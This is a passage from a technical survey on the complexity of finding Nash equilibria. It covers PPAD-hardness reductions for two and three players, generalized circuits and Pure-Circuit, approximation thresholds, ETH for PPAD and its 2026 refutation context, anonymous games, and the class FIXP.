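Daskalakis and colleagues announced in September 2005 that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. That November, *Three-Player Games Are Hard* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2005) proved the same for three players. Chen and Deng independently found a different proof. One way to reduce the number of players to three is to redesign the addition and multiplication gadgets so that no player depends on more than two others. The new gadget passes its inputs through intermediate players at an eighth of their size, and one of these players has three actions instead of two. The gadget can multiply the error by as much as 81, but the starting error can be made small enough to compensate.

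Games with any fixed number of players above three are no harder than three-player games, because the gadgets can also calculate the expected payoffs in these larger games. A ten-player game, for example, translates into a three-player game. Bubelis had already shown in the 1970s that three-player games are as hard as games with more players, but researchers in the area made no further use of this result for three decades.

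A few months after the first announcement, Chen and Deng proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete as well. Many people had expected it to be easier, partly because a two-player game whose payoffs are fractions always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions. The method of representatives also seemed to fail with only two players, because two inputs that affect the same helper need different representatives, and the helper needs a third.

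Daskalakis and colleagues later showed that a simple change to their own construction gives the same result. The addition gadget gives w separate payoffs for v₁ and v₂, so v₁ and v₂ never have to act at the same time. Suppose Alice represents w, and Bob represents v₁, v₂ and v₃ and chooses each with probability 0.001. If p[v₁] = 0.3 and p[v₂] = 0.4, Alice's payoff is 0.0003 + 0.0004 = 0.0007 from "w plays 0" and 0.001 × p[v₃] from "w plays 1". These payoffs are equal when p[v₃] = 0.7, as before.

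Payoffs like these, which are sums of separate contributions from other players, remove the need for a third representative. It is enough to divide the small players into two sides, with no player affecting anyone on the same side. The construction never needs the product gadget, because it only multiplies numbers by constants. The logic gates need new payoffs:

| Gate with inputs a and b | Payoff for playing 0 | Payoff for playing 1 |
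|---|---|---|
| OR | 1/4 | p[a]/2 + p[b]/2 |
| AND | 3/4 | p[a]/2 + p[b]/2 |
| NOT (input a only) | p[a] | 1 − p[a] |

If exactly one input is 1, playing 1 gives a payoff of 1/2. Playing 0 gives 1/4 in the OR gate and 3/4 in the AND gate, so the OR gate outputs 1 and the AND gate outputs 0. An extra player copies the output of each logic or comparison gadget, which keeps the two sides separate.

Chen and colleagues store numbers directly in the mixed strategies of two players, without using graphical games, and carry out each operation by making small changes to the payoffs. Either way, an equilibrium of the two-player game reveals an endpoint of the original graph. The Lemke–Howson algorithm shows that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD, so the problem is PPAD-complete.

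These reductions do not ensure that each endpoint corresponds to exactly one equilibrium. Chen and colleagues asked in 2009 whether a reduction could do this. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* gives such a reduction for graphs without the local inconsistencies described earlier. Sources other than 0 correspond to equilibria with index −1, and sinks to equilibria with index +1. The 3-bit graph with endpoints 001, 100 and 110 would therefore become a game with exactly three equilibria, one with index −1 and two with index +1. Ghosh, Goldberg and Hollender had already independently found a one-to-one correspondence.

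### Generalized circuits

The hardness proof needs only players who store numbers and gadgets that perform operations on them, such as addition, subtraction and comparison. Chen and colleagues introduced the generalized circuit problem, which involves the same arithmetic without the players.

A generalized circuit consists of nodes and gates. Each node holds a number between 0 and 1, and each gate sets a condition on one output node, given the values of at most two input nodes. No node is the output of more than one gate. The task is to find values for all the nodes that satisfy every gate to within ε:

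| Gate | Required output for inputs a and b |
|---|---|
| Constant c | c |
| Copy | a |
| Multiplication by a constant c | ca, or 1 if this is greater than 1 |
| Addition | a + b, or 1 if this is greater than 1 |
| Subtraction | a − b, or 0 if this is negative |
| Comparison | 1 if a is less than b by more than ε, 0 if it is greater by more than ε, and otherwise any value |
| OR, AND, NOT | the usual result if the inputs are within ε of 0 or 1, and otherwise any value |

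Unlike an ordinary circuit, a generalized circuit can contain loops. Suppose one gate requires b = a/2 and two others together require a = 1 − b. We can't compute either value first, because each depends on the other. The only exact solution is a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, and 2/3 is the fixed point of the function x ↦ 1 − x/2. With ε = 0.01, a = 0.66 and b = 0.34 are also acceptable.

A solution always exists because we can replace each gate with its gadget and apply Nash's theorem to the resulting game. This reduction also shows that the problem is in PPAD. It is PPAD-hard because these gates are enough to extract the digits of a point's coordinates, run the colouring circuit at nearby points, average the results and feed them back into the coordinates.

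The hardness proof for games therefore has two parts. The first reduces End of the Line to a fixed-point problem, and that problem to a generalized circuit, and does not involve games. The second replaces each gate with a few players. To prove that another equilibrium problem is PPAD-hard, one can reuse the first part and only has to build each gate within the new problem.

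## How accurate an equilibrium can be found quickly?

The hardness proof for two-player games covers equilibria whose error shrinks as the game grows. In practice, an error of 1% of the largest payoff may be good enough, however large the game is. The difficulty of finding an ε-Nash equilibrium depends on how small ε has to be. For two players, a wide gap remains between the errors that fast algorithms achieve and the errors at which the problem appears to be hard.

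### Errors that shrink as the game grows

Daskalakis and colleagues first proved hardness for exponentially small errors, such as ε = 2⁻ⁿ in a game with n actions per player. This did not rule out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε, because an FPTAS may take 2ⁿ steps when ε = 2⁻ⁿ. Chen and colleagues later proved hardness for ε = 1/nᶜ, where c is a constant. An FPTAS would run in polynomial time at that error, so none exists unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

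Their result also bears on whether hard games are rare exceptions. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that the simplex algorithm, despite its slow cases, becomes fast if one adds a little random noise to any input. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if its expected running time, after noise of size σ, is polynomial in the size of the input and 1/σ. The Lemke–Howson algorithm is also slow only on special games, so one might hope for the same there. Chen and colleagues showed that no algorithm for two-player equilibria has polynomial smoothed complexity, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm:

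1. Take any game with payoffs between 0 and 1, and change each payoff by an independent random amount of at most σ.
2. Find an exact equilibrium of the new game. The noise changes every expected payoff by at most σ, so a deviation that gains nothing in the new game gains at most 2σ in the original one.
3. With σ = 1/(2n), the result is a 1/n-Nash equilibrium of the original game, which is PPAD-hard to find.

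### The sampling algorithm

The problem becomes much easier if the error is a constant. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player picks uniformly at random from a short list of actions, possibly with repeats. The proof takes samples from an exact equilibrium:

1. Let (x, y) be an exact equilibrium of a game with n actions per player. Draw k actions independently from x and k from y. Let x′ be the strategy of picking uniformly from the first list, and y′ the strategy of picking uniformly from the second.
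2. Consider any one of Alice's actions. Its payoff against y′ is the average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, whose expected value is the action's payoff against y. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, these two payoffs differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2).
3. The two players have 2n actions between them. The probability that at least one action's payoff is off by more than ε/2 is therefore at most 4n·e^(−kε²/2), which is less than 1 if k > 2 ln(4n)/ε². So for such a k, there must be a pair of lists for which no payoff is off by more than ε/2.
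4. Take such a pair. Every action on Alice's list is a best response to y, because x uses only best responses. Against y′, its payoff is at most ε/2 lower, and no other action's payoff is more than ε/2 higher. All the actions that Alice uses are therefore within ε of her best one. The same holds for Bob, so (x′, y′) is an ε-Nash equilibrium, and even a well-supported one.

Drawing these samples requires already knowing an equilibrium, so the algorithm instead tries every pair of lists of length k and checks each pair. Each player has at most nᵏ lists, so there are at most n²ᵏ pairs. Since k is about 2 ln(4n)/ε², the running time is **n^O(log n / ε²)**.

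With a million actions per player and ε = 0.1, lists of 3,041 actions are long enough, but there are up to 10^36,492 pairs of lists, too many for the algorithm to be of practical use. The algorithm is important in theory because its running time for a constant ε is quasi-polynomial, which means that the exponent grows only like a power of log n. If n = 2²⁰, for example, n^(log₂ n) is 2⁴⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ has more than 300,000 digits. If finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game were PPAD-hard for some constant ε, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Most researchers do not expect such algorithms to exist for all of PPAD, so they do not expect a proof of PPAD-hardness either.

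### The best error in polynomial time

An algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou finds an approximate equilibrium with an error of at most 1/2 in three steps. It picks any action a for Alice, finds Bob's best response b to a, and then finds Alice's best response c to b. Alice plays a and c with probability 1/2 each, and Bob plays b. Alice plays a best response half the time, so she can gain at most 1/2 by deviating. Bob's action is a best response to half of Alice's play, so he can also gain at most 1/2. In the coin game, with the payoffs rescaled to 0 and 1, if a is heads, then Bob plays tails and Alice mixes heads and tails equally. She could gain exactly 1/2 by always playing tails, so the algorithm cannot guarantee an error below 1/2.

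Later algorithms lowered the error to 0.382 + δ, 0.364 and then 0.3393 + δ, where δ can be made arbitrarily small. The last of these, by Tsaknakis and Spirakis, has two phases. It first adjusts both mixed strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains, until no small change reduces it further. It then combines these strategies with certain best responses to them. Its error bound remained the best for fifteen years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis refined the second phase and reached 1/3 + δ in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022).

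These two algorithms do no better than their guarantees on some games, so going below 1/3 took a new algorithm. In October 2026, Li and Li reached about **0.30954 + δ** in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, using new ways of mixing the strategies in the second phase. They used OpenAI's Codex to search for the algorithm and develop the proof. An earlier preprint by Davit Gondauri reported an improvement on 1/3 of just 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) also goes below 1/3 for symmetric games, in which both players have the same actions and face the same payoffs.

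The guarantees get worse with more players. The best guaranteed error for three players is 1/2 + δ. For any fixed number k of players, polynomial-time algorithms achieve 1 − 1/k, and the errors of the known improvements also approach 1 as k grows. An error of 1 guarantees nothing, since every choice of strategies is a 1-Nash equilibrium.

### Constant errors with many players

The sampling algorithm is quasi-polynomial only if the number of players is small. With m players, even two candidate strategies per player give 2ᵐ combinations to check. A full payoff table would also grow exponentially with m, but some games have much shorter descriptions. In a polymatrix game, for example, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, using the same strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs.

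Aviad Rubinstein proved in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-complete for some constant ε > 0, even if every player has two actions and at most three neighbours. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, this rules out a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS), which runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε.

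The coloured grid of Chen and colleagues cannot give this result. If the d colours that each push along one coordinate all have weight 1/d and the last colour is missing, the total displacement is only 1/d in each coordinate. When the allowed error is constant and d is large, an algorithm could return such a point even though it is not near any place where all the colours meet. Rubinstein instead embedded the lines with a technique from Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis's lower bound on function evaluations. The resulting function moves every point by at least a constant amount in some coordinate, except near the endpoints.

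This function also needs less averaging. When a point is near two or more boundaries between small cubes, the displacement is almost the same in all of these cubes, so it does not matter if the comparison gadgets identify the wrong cube. Near a single boundary, a constant number of sample points is enough, because at most one of them can be too close to the boundary.

Another difficulty is that a value may have to reach many gates, while each player can have only a few neighbours. Copying the value through a chain of gates would add a little error at every step. Rubinstein instead converts the value to a string of 0s and 1s, copies the string with NOT gates, which do not let errors build up, and converts the copies back to numbers.

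Rubinstein's theorem shows that some constant error ε is hard to reach, but the constant its proof gives is extremely small. The theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm with an error of 0.001, which would be accurate enough for most practical needs.

### Pure-Circuit

To obtain explicit constants, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *PURE-CIRCUIT*, defined a problem with no error parameter at all. Pure-Circuit resembles the generalized circuit problem, but each node has one of only three values: 0, 1 or ⊥. The symbol ⊥ stands for any number strictly between 0 and 1, and carries no information. As in generalized circuits, loops are possible, and each node is the output of exactly one gate. The task is to find values that satisfy every gate. Two types of gate are enough:

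| Gate | Input | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| NOR (two inputs, one output) | both 0 | 1 |
| | at least one 1 | 0 |
| | anything else | any value |
| PURIFY (one input, two outputs) | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| | ⊥ | any two values, not both ⊥ |

One example is a circuit with three nodes, u, v and w, where a PURIFY gate has input u and outputs v and w, and a NOR gate has inputs v and w and output u. If u = 0, then v and w are both 0, so NOR requires u = 1. If u = 1, then v and w are both 1, so NOR requires u = 0. So u must be ⊥, and PURIFY then requires at least one of v and w to be 0 or 1. Neither can be 1, since NOR would then give u = 0, and they cannot both be 0, since NOR would then give u = 1. The circuit therefore has exactly two solutions, in which one of v and w is 0 and the other is ⊥.

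Without PURIFY, the problem would be trivial, because giving every node the value ⊥ would satisfy all the gates. The rule for NOR is "robust", meaning that a single input of 1 forces the output to be 0 even if the other input is ⊥. Deligkas and colleagues showed that without this robustness, the problem can also be solved in polynomial time. We can replace NOR with NAND, or with NOT and either OR or AND, as long as the rules for two-input gates are robust in the same way.

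The problem is in PPAD because we can write the gates as a continuous function and look for its fixed points. To prove that it is PPAD-hard, Deligkas and colleagues start from a version of Sperner's lemma on a d-dimensional grid with m points along each side. A circuit gives every point d signs. The i-th sign is + where coordinate i is smallest and − where it is largest. A solution is a set of neighbouring points among which every one of the d signs takes both values. The reduction has five steps:

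1. Store each coordinate in m nodes, as the number of nodes with the value 1. If one of these nodes is ambiguous, the coordinate is uncertain by only 1.
2. Use trees of PURIFY gates to make 3dm² copies of the point. Each tree has at most one output of ⊥, so all but dm of the copies consist entirely of 0s and 1s.
3. Compute the signs of every copy with logic gates, writing + as 1 and − as 0. The results are correct for all the good copies.
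4. For each coordinate, sort the results. An AND gate gives the smaller of two bits and an OR gate the larger. Because these gates are robust, the 0s end up at one end and the 1s at the other, with any ambiguous values between them.
5. Choose m widely spaced values from the sorted list and feed them back into the m nodes that store the coordinate. At most one of them is ambiguous, so the good copies are all neighbouring points.

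Suppose all the good copies had + as their i-th sign. The feedback would then set all m nodes to 1, which puts coordinate i at its largest value. But the sign there is −, so this is impossible. The same argument shows that the good copies can't all have −, so they contain a solution.

A reduction from Pure-Circuit loses little accuracy because it has to build only two or three gates, and their rules are loose. The next table gives the thresholds for several problems. Payoffs in a graphical game need not be sums of separate payoffs, as they are in a polymatrix game. A threshold game assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to the nodes of a directed graph. A node's value must be 0 if the values of the nodes pointing to it add up to more than a threshold plus ε, and 1 if they add up to less than the threshold minus ε.

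| Problem | PPAD-complete | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized circuits | ε < 1/6 | ε ≥ 1/6 |
| Threshold games | ε < 1/6 | ε ≥ 1/6 |
| Two-action polymatrix games, well-supported | ε < 1/3 | ε ≥ 1/3 |
| Two-action polymatrix games, ordinary | ε < 0.088 | ε ≥ 1/3 |
| Two-action graphical games, ordinary | ε < 1/2 | ε ≥ 1/2 |
| Two-action graphical games, well-supported | ε < 1 | only the trivial case ε = 1 |

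*Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (2022) gives the thresholds for graphical games. An error of 1/2 is easy to achieve. If every player plays both actions equally often, each player's payoff is halfway between the payoffs of the two actions, so switching to the better action gains at most 1/2. Finding an equilibrium with an error below 1/2 by any constant amount is PPAD-hard.

For generalized circuits, Deligkas and colleagues proved hardness for ε < 0.1, and the only known algorithm gave every node the value 1/2, which works for ε ≥ 1/2. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos) closed this gap in October 2026. It proves hardness for every ε below 1/6, using a PURIFY gate built from twelve ordinary gates, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every constant ε of at least 1/6. Errors above 1/6 need separate treatment because a solution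 for one error may not be a solution for a larger one. Suppose a NOT gate has input 0.18 and output 0.5. With ε = 1/6, the input is too large to count as 0, so any output is acceptable. With ε = 0.2, the input does count as 0, so the output must be at least 0.8.

Pure-Circuit also gives a result for two-player games when the allowed error is a fraction of a player's payoff instead of a fixed amount. The sampling argument is too coarse for this kind of error when payoffs are small. Deligkas and colleagues showed that finding a well-supported equilibrium with a relative error of 1/57 is PPAD-complete for two players, even if no payoff is negative.

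A solver could also be allowed to ignore some of the gates. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that, for some positive constants ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates of a generalized circuit to within ε. They called this conjecture PCP for PPAD, after a similar theorem about NP. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) shows that the conjecture is equivalent to the same statement about Pure-Circuit. OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) explains that the announced proof is of the conjecture's original form, in which the reduction may lengthen the instance by only a polylogarithmic factor. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm for every δ above 1/5, so the conjecture cannot hold for such δ unless every problem in PPAD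 can be solved in polynomial time.

### A lower bound for two players

For two-player games and a constant ε, the most one can expect to prove is that no algorithm is much faster than the sampling algorithm. This requires a stronger assumption than End of the Line having no polynomial-time algorithm. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein also proposed such an assumption, ETH for PPAD, which is the hypothesis that End of the Line takes at least 2^(M/(log M)ᶜ) steps for some constant c, where M is the length of the description of S and P.

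Under this hypothesis, Rubinstein proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that there is a constant ε > 0 for which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes n^(log^(1−o(1)) n) steps. The o(1) term approaches 0 as n grows. The sampling algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps, so the two bounds nearly match.

Merging many small players into two representatives does not work here, because if each representative chooses a given small player with probability 0.001, even a tiny constant error in the two-player game leaves that small player's behaviour unconstrained. In Rubinstein's reduction, roughly speaking, one action specifies the values of many parts of the construction at once. An instance of length M becomes a game with about n = 2^√M actions, ignoring lower-order terms in the exponent, so log₂ n = √M and n^(log₂ n) = 2^M. For example, if M = 10,000, the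 game has about 2¹⁰⁰ actions and n^(log₂ n) is 2^10,000. An algorithm much faster than n^(log n) would therefore solve End of the Line in far fewer than 2^M steps.

*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extended the lower bound to errors that shrink as the game grows. The required time is n^((log n/ε²)^(1−o(1))), so the 1/ε² factor in the sampling algorithm's exponent is also close to optimal, as long as ε is much larger than 1/√n. Golowich assumed both ETH for PPAD and PCP for PPAD. If OpenAI's proof of PCP for PPAD is correct, the result needs only ETH for PPAD.

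Rubinstein's constant is again tiny. For two players, nobody knows the smallest error between it and 0.30954 that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve. With more players, even much larger errors are hard to achieve. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that for every constant ε < 1, the problem requires quasi-polynomial time for some fixed number of players, assuming ETH for PPAD. For ε = 0.99, this number must be more than 100, because known algorithms achieve an error of 1 − 1/100 with 100 players.

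The reduction starts from a game G, such as Rubinstein's, whose equilibria are hard to find even to within a small constant error. It builds a new game in which each player names a sequence of t action combinations in G, one per round. In every round, a combination scores highly if its actions do well in G against the combinations that all the players have named. A filter then removes a fixed share of the total weight from low-scoring sequences. A player wins 1 if its sequence keeps its full weight through all the rounds, and 0 otherwise. Since little weight remains at the end, the average payoff is close to 0. If no round produced an approximate equilibrium of G, a player could name the highest-scoring combination in each round and win almost every time, gaining close to 1, which is more than ε. Every ε-Nash equilibrium of the new game therefore yields an approximate equilibrium of G.

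### Anonymous games

Under ETH for PPAD, there is also a sharp threshold for the error that can be reached in polynomial time in anonymous games. In these games, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many other players choose each action. An example is commuters who choose between routes and care only about congestion. Suppose there are n players and a fixed number of actions. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart found an algorithm that reaches an error of n^(−a) in polynomial time, for every constant a below 1. Zhengyang Liu proved in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* that an error of 1/n takes n^(log^(1−o(1)) n) steps under ETH for PPAD, even with three actions. Smaller errors are at least as hard, so the threshold is exactly a = 1. Known algorithms reach an error of 1/n in quasi-polynomial time.

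Payoffs that depend only on how many players choose each strategy can encode End of the Line, even though the reduction needs to read the strategies of individual players. This is possible because a count contains more information than its average. Suppose that two opponents choose A with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2, or with probabilities 1 and 0. The average number choosing A is one in either case, but the probability that both choose A is 1/4 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a payoff for "both choose A" distinguishes the two cases.

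Liu gives each player a different reference probability as a label and stores a value as a small shift from it. With three actions, a mixed strategy has two free coordinates, so the labels can form a square grid. To read the value of one player out of m, a payoff rule has to pick out a row and a column, each from about √m possibilities, whereas with labels along a single line it would have to separate all m players at once. This reduction gives a game with about 2^√M players, again ignoring lower-order terms, and the lower bound follows as it did for two-player games.

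### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

ETH for PPAD takes its name from the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which every clause contains three variables or their negations. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted this in October 2026 by publishing an algorithm that takes 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, up to a polynomial factor, along with a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass then found an 18-page elementary proof, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

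The exponent is smaller than n by a factor that grows very slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, log log n/√(log n) is 1 when n = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and drops to 1/2 only when n = 2²⁵⁶.

Deng and colleagues state in a footnote that the new algorithms do not directly contradict ETH for PPAD, because that hypothesis is defined to already allow polylogarithmic savings in the exponent. They give no calculation, but we can derive one by writing End of the Line as a formula. Let s be the total number of gates in S and P, plus n, the number of bits in a vertex's name.

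1. Introduce a variable for each bit of an unknown vertex v, and one for each gate when S runs on v and P runs on the result.
2. Add clauses that force every gate to have the right value. For a gate c = a AND b, these are (a or not c), (b or not c) and (c or not a or not b).
3. Add about 2n variables, with suitable clauses, to express the condition P(S(v)) ≠ v. This is the first of the two tests for a solution. It is enough on its own, because the line from 0 always ends at a vertex that passes it.
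4. The formula has at most 3s variables. To find v, fix its bits one at a time and use the new algorithm to check after each choice that the formula is still satisfiable.

This solves End of the Line in 2^O(s log log s/√(log s)) steps. To compare this with ETH for PPAD, we have to express it in terms of M. A description of a circuit says where each gate's inputs come from, which takes about log s bits for each, so M is proportional to s log s. In terms of M, the running time is therefore 2^O(M log log M/(log M)^1.5). The effect depends on how one states the hypothesis:

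| Claimed minimum time for End of the Line | Status |
|---|---|
| 2^(cs), for circuits of size s | false, by the new algorithm |
| 2^(cM), for a description of M bits | false already before 2026, since trying every vertex takes only 2^O(M/log M) |
| 2^(M/(log M)ᶜ), for some constant c (ETH for PPAD) | still open |
| 2^(cn), for vertices of n bits and circuits of any polynomial size | still open |

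These conclusions about the stricter forms follow from the derivation, not from a published theorem. The new algorithm does not refute the last form because the formula needs a variable for every gate. If the circuits have n log n gates, the algorithm's exponent is at least about n√(log n), so it is slower than trying all 2ⁿ vertices. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for several graph problems, whose natural encodings also need about n log n variables.

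ETH for PPAD is nevertheless less secure than it was. The encoding shows that a further improvement for 3-SAT, to 2^(n^0.99) steps for example, would refute it. But the lower bounds for games need only a weaker assumption. Rubinstein's game has about 2^√M actions, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would solve End of the Line in about 2^√M steps. Assuming that End of the Line takes more than 2^(M^0.51) steps is enough to rule out such an algorithm. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) likewise relies on a weak hypothesis for lines with a potential, a number that increases along every edge.

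Other lower bounds for equilibria assume ETH itself. In 2015, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein proved that if ETH is true, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible takes quasi-polynomial time. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016) used similar methods for other restrictions on the equilibrium. The reduction starts with a formula of size m and a game in which a referee asks each of two players about a separately chosen random set of about √m parts of the formula. By the birthday paradox, the two sets usually overlap, so the referee can catch players whose answers are inconsistent. Each player has about 2^√m possible answers, and the resulting two-player game has roughly that many actions.

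The reduction is still valid. It shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for such equilibria would solve 3-SAT in about 2^√m steps, up to polylogarithmic factors in the exponent. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is much slower than that, so it gives no faster way to find these equilibria. The lower bound's original assumption no longer holds, but if 3-SAT takes at least 2^(m^(1−o(1))) steps, which is still possible, the bound becomes n^(log^(1−o(1)) n), almost as strong as before.

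Lower bounds that depended on the exact exponent have been affected more. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), which concerns the shortest network connecting given points, recovers nearly matching bounds from a weaker form of ETH. It also notes that many questions about whether known algorithms are optimal have reopened, and that theorists disagree about whether the weaker hypothesis is reasonable.

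## What changes when the exact fixed point is wanted?

A point that f barely moves can be far from every fixed point. For example, the function f(x) = (1 − δ)x on [0,1], where δ is tiny, moves the point 1 by only δ, but its only fixed point is 0, at the other end of the interval. PPAD captures the search for points that f barely moves. Finding a point close to a true fixed point appears to be harder in general. The class for exact fixed points is FIXP.

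### Small displacement and small distance

If f has Lipschitz constant L, it moves any point within distance r of a fixed point by at most (L + 1)r, so a point near a fixed point is an approximate fixed point. Whether an approximate fixed point is near a fixed point depends on the function. For example, f(x) = (1 − δ)x moves x by δx, so a point that f moves by at most 0.01δ is within 0.01 of the fixed point. This function is not a hard case, because writing down 0.01δ takes only a few more digits than writing down δ.

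The same argument works for any contraction, a function f that multiplies every distance by at most some β < 1. If f moves x by s, then x is within s/(1 − β) of the fixed point. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) conclude in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* that approximating the fixed point of a contraction is in PPAD, provided that f is easy to compute and 1 − β is at worst exponentially small.

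For other functions, the displacement may have to be so small that even writing it down takes exponentially many digits. Squaring 1/2 repeatedly, m times, gives t = 2^(−2ᵐ), which is already below 10⁻³⁰⁸ for m = 10. Etessami and Yannakakis constructed a four-player game, of size polynomial in m, in which the first player's probabilities for two particular actions are proportional to t and 2t. The fourth player earns 1 for matching the first player's action, so in the only equilibrium the fourth player always chooses the more likely of the two. Always choosing the other lowers the fourth player's expected payoff by less than t. The result is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε < t in which the fourth player's probabilities of 0 and 1 are swapped compared with the exact equilibrium.

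For every two-player game and every distance r, there is an ε with only polynomially many digits such that every ε-Nash equilibrium is within r of an exact one.

### A game with an irrational equilibrium

In a two-player game, the expected payoff of each of Alice's actions is a sum of Bob's probabilities, each multiplied by a payoff. Once we know which actions the players use, the conditions for an equilibrium are linear equations and inequalities. If the payoffs are rational and these conditions have a solution, they have a rational one. With three players, each expected payoff involves products of two opponents' probabilities, so the equations are not linear.

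In a three-player example based on a construction by Bubelis, Alice chooses 0 or 1, while Bob and Carol each choose 0, 1 or 2.

- Alice gets nothing if she plays 0. If she plays 1, she gets 2, 0 or −1, depending on whether Bob plays 0, 1 or 2.
- Bob gets 1 if he matches Carol.
- Carol gets 1 if her number comes just after Bob's in the cycle 0 → 1 → 2 → 0. She loses 1 if Alice plays 0 and Carol matches Bob, and also if Alice plays 1 and Carol plays 0.

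Let a be the probability that Alice plays 0, and let b₀, b₁ and b₂ be Bob's probabilities. Carol's expected payoffs are:

| Carol plays | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | b₂ − ab₀ − (1 − a) |
| 1 | b₀ − ab₁ |
| 2 | b₁ − ab₂ |

These always add up to 0. In equilibrium each must be 0, since otherwise Bob would sometimes play a number that Carol never plays, and he would do better to switch. So b₀ = ab₁ and b₁ = ab₂, and Bob's probabilities are in the ratio a² : a : 1. Alice's expected payoff from playing 1 therefore has the same sign as 2a² − 1.

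If 2a² − 1 were positive, Alice would always play 1, making a = 0 and 2a² − 1 negative. If it were negative, she would always play 0, making a = 1 and 2a² − 1 positive. So 2a² = 1, and Alice plays 0 with probability a = 1/√2, or about 0.707. Carol plays each number with probability 1/3, which makes Bob indifferent too. This is the only equilibrium.

Alice's payoffs 2, 0 and −1 are the coefficients of the polynomial 2a² + 0a − 1. Other coefficients can make her probability the root of a different polynomial.

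### FIXP

No computer can print all the digits of 1/√2. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, therefore stresses that we must specify what information about a solution we want to compute, because different tasks can have different complexity.

Etessami and Yannakakis defined FIXP as the class of problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a continuous function from a cube to itself, where the function is computed by an arithmetic circuit. The circuit can use rational constants, and its gates add, subtract, multiply, divide and take the maximum or minimum of real numbers. The reductions have to turn one real solution into another, so the definition keeps this step simple. Each coordinate of the new solution must be a rational multiple of one coordinate of the old solution, plus a rational constant.

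*The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) points out that FIXP is not directly comparable with PPAD or TFNP, because its solutions are real numbers. FIXPₐ is the version for ordinary computers. Its input also includes a distance r, and the task is to find a rational point within r of some exact fixed point.

Nash's map uses only the operations allowed in an arithmetic circuit, so finding an exact equilibrium is in FIXP for any fixed number of players. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that the problem is FIXP-complete for three or more players, and that approximating an equilibrium in distance is FIXPₐ-complete. The hardness proof has four main steps:

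1. Rewrite the circuit so that the value of every gate is between 0 and 1. The original values may be doubly exponentially large, so the new circuit multiplies them by a tiny number that it computes by repeated squaring.
2. Replace each gate with a copy of Bubelis's game, using other players' probabilities as coefficients. To divide p by q, for example, use the polynomial qx − p, whose root is p/q. The polynomial x² − q gives a square root.
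3. Connect the outputs of the circuit to its inputs, so that every equilibrium encodes a fixed point.
4. Merge all the players into three with another construction by Bubelis.

The game can compute the maximum of p and q as (p + q)/2 + √((p − q)²)/2, so it doesn't need a comparison gadget. This avoids the ties that complicated the PPAD-hardness proof, and the game's equilibria encode exact fixed points.

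### Comparing sums of square roots

An algorithm can solve any problem in FIXPₐ with polynomial memory. It describes the gates with polynomial equations and inequalities, then narrows down each coordinate of a solution using a known method for deciding whether such a system can be satisfied. Etessami and Yannakakis knew of no better general bound. There is no obvious way to check a proposed answer quickly, because evaluating f at a point shows how far f moves the point, but not how far the point is from the nearest fixed point.

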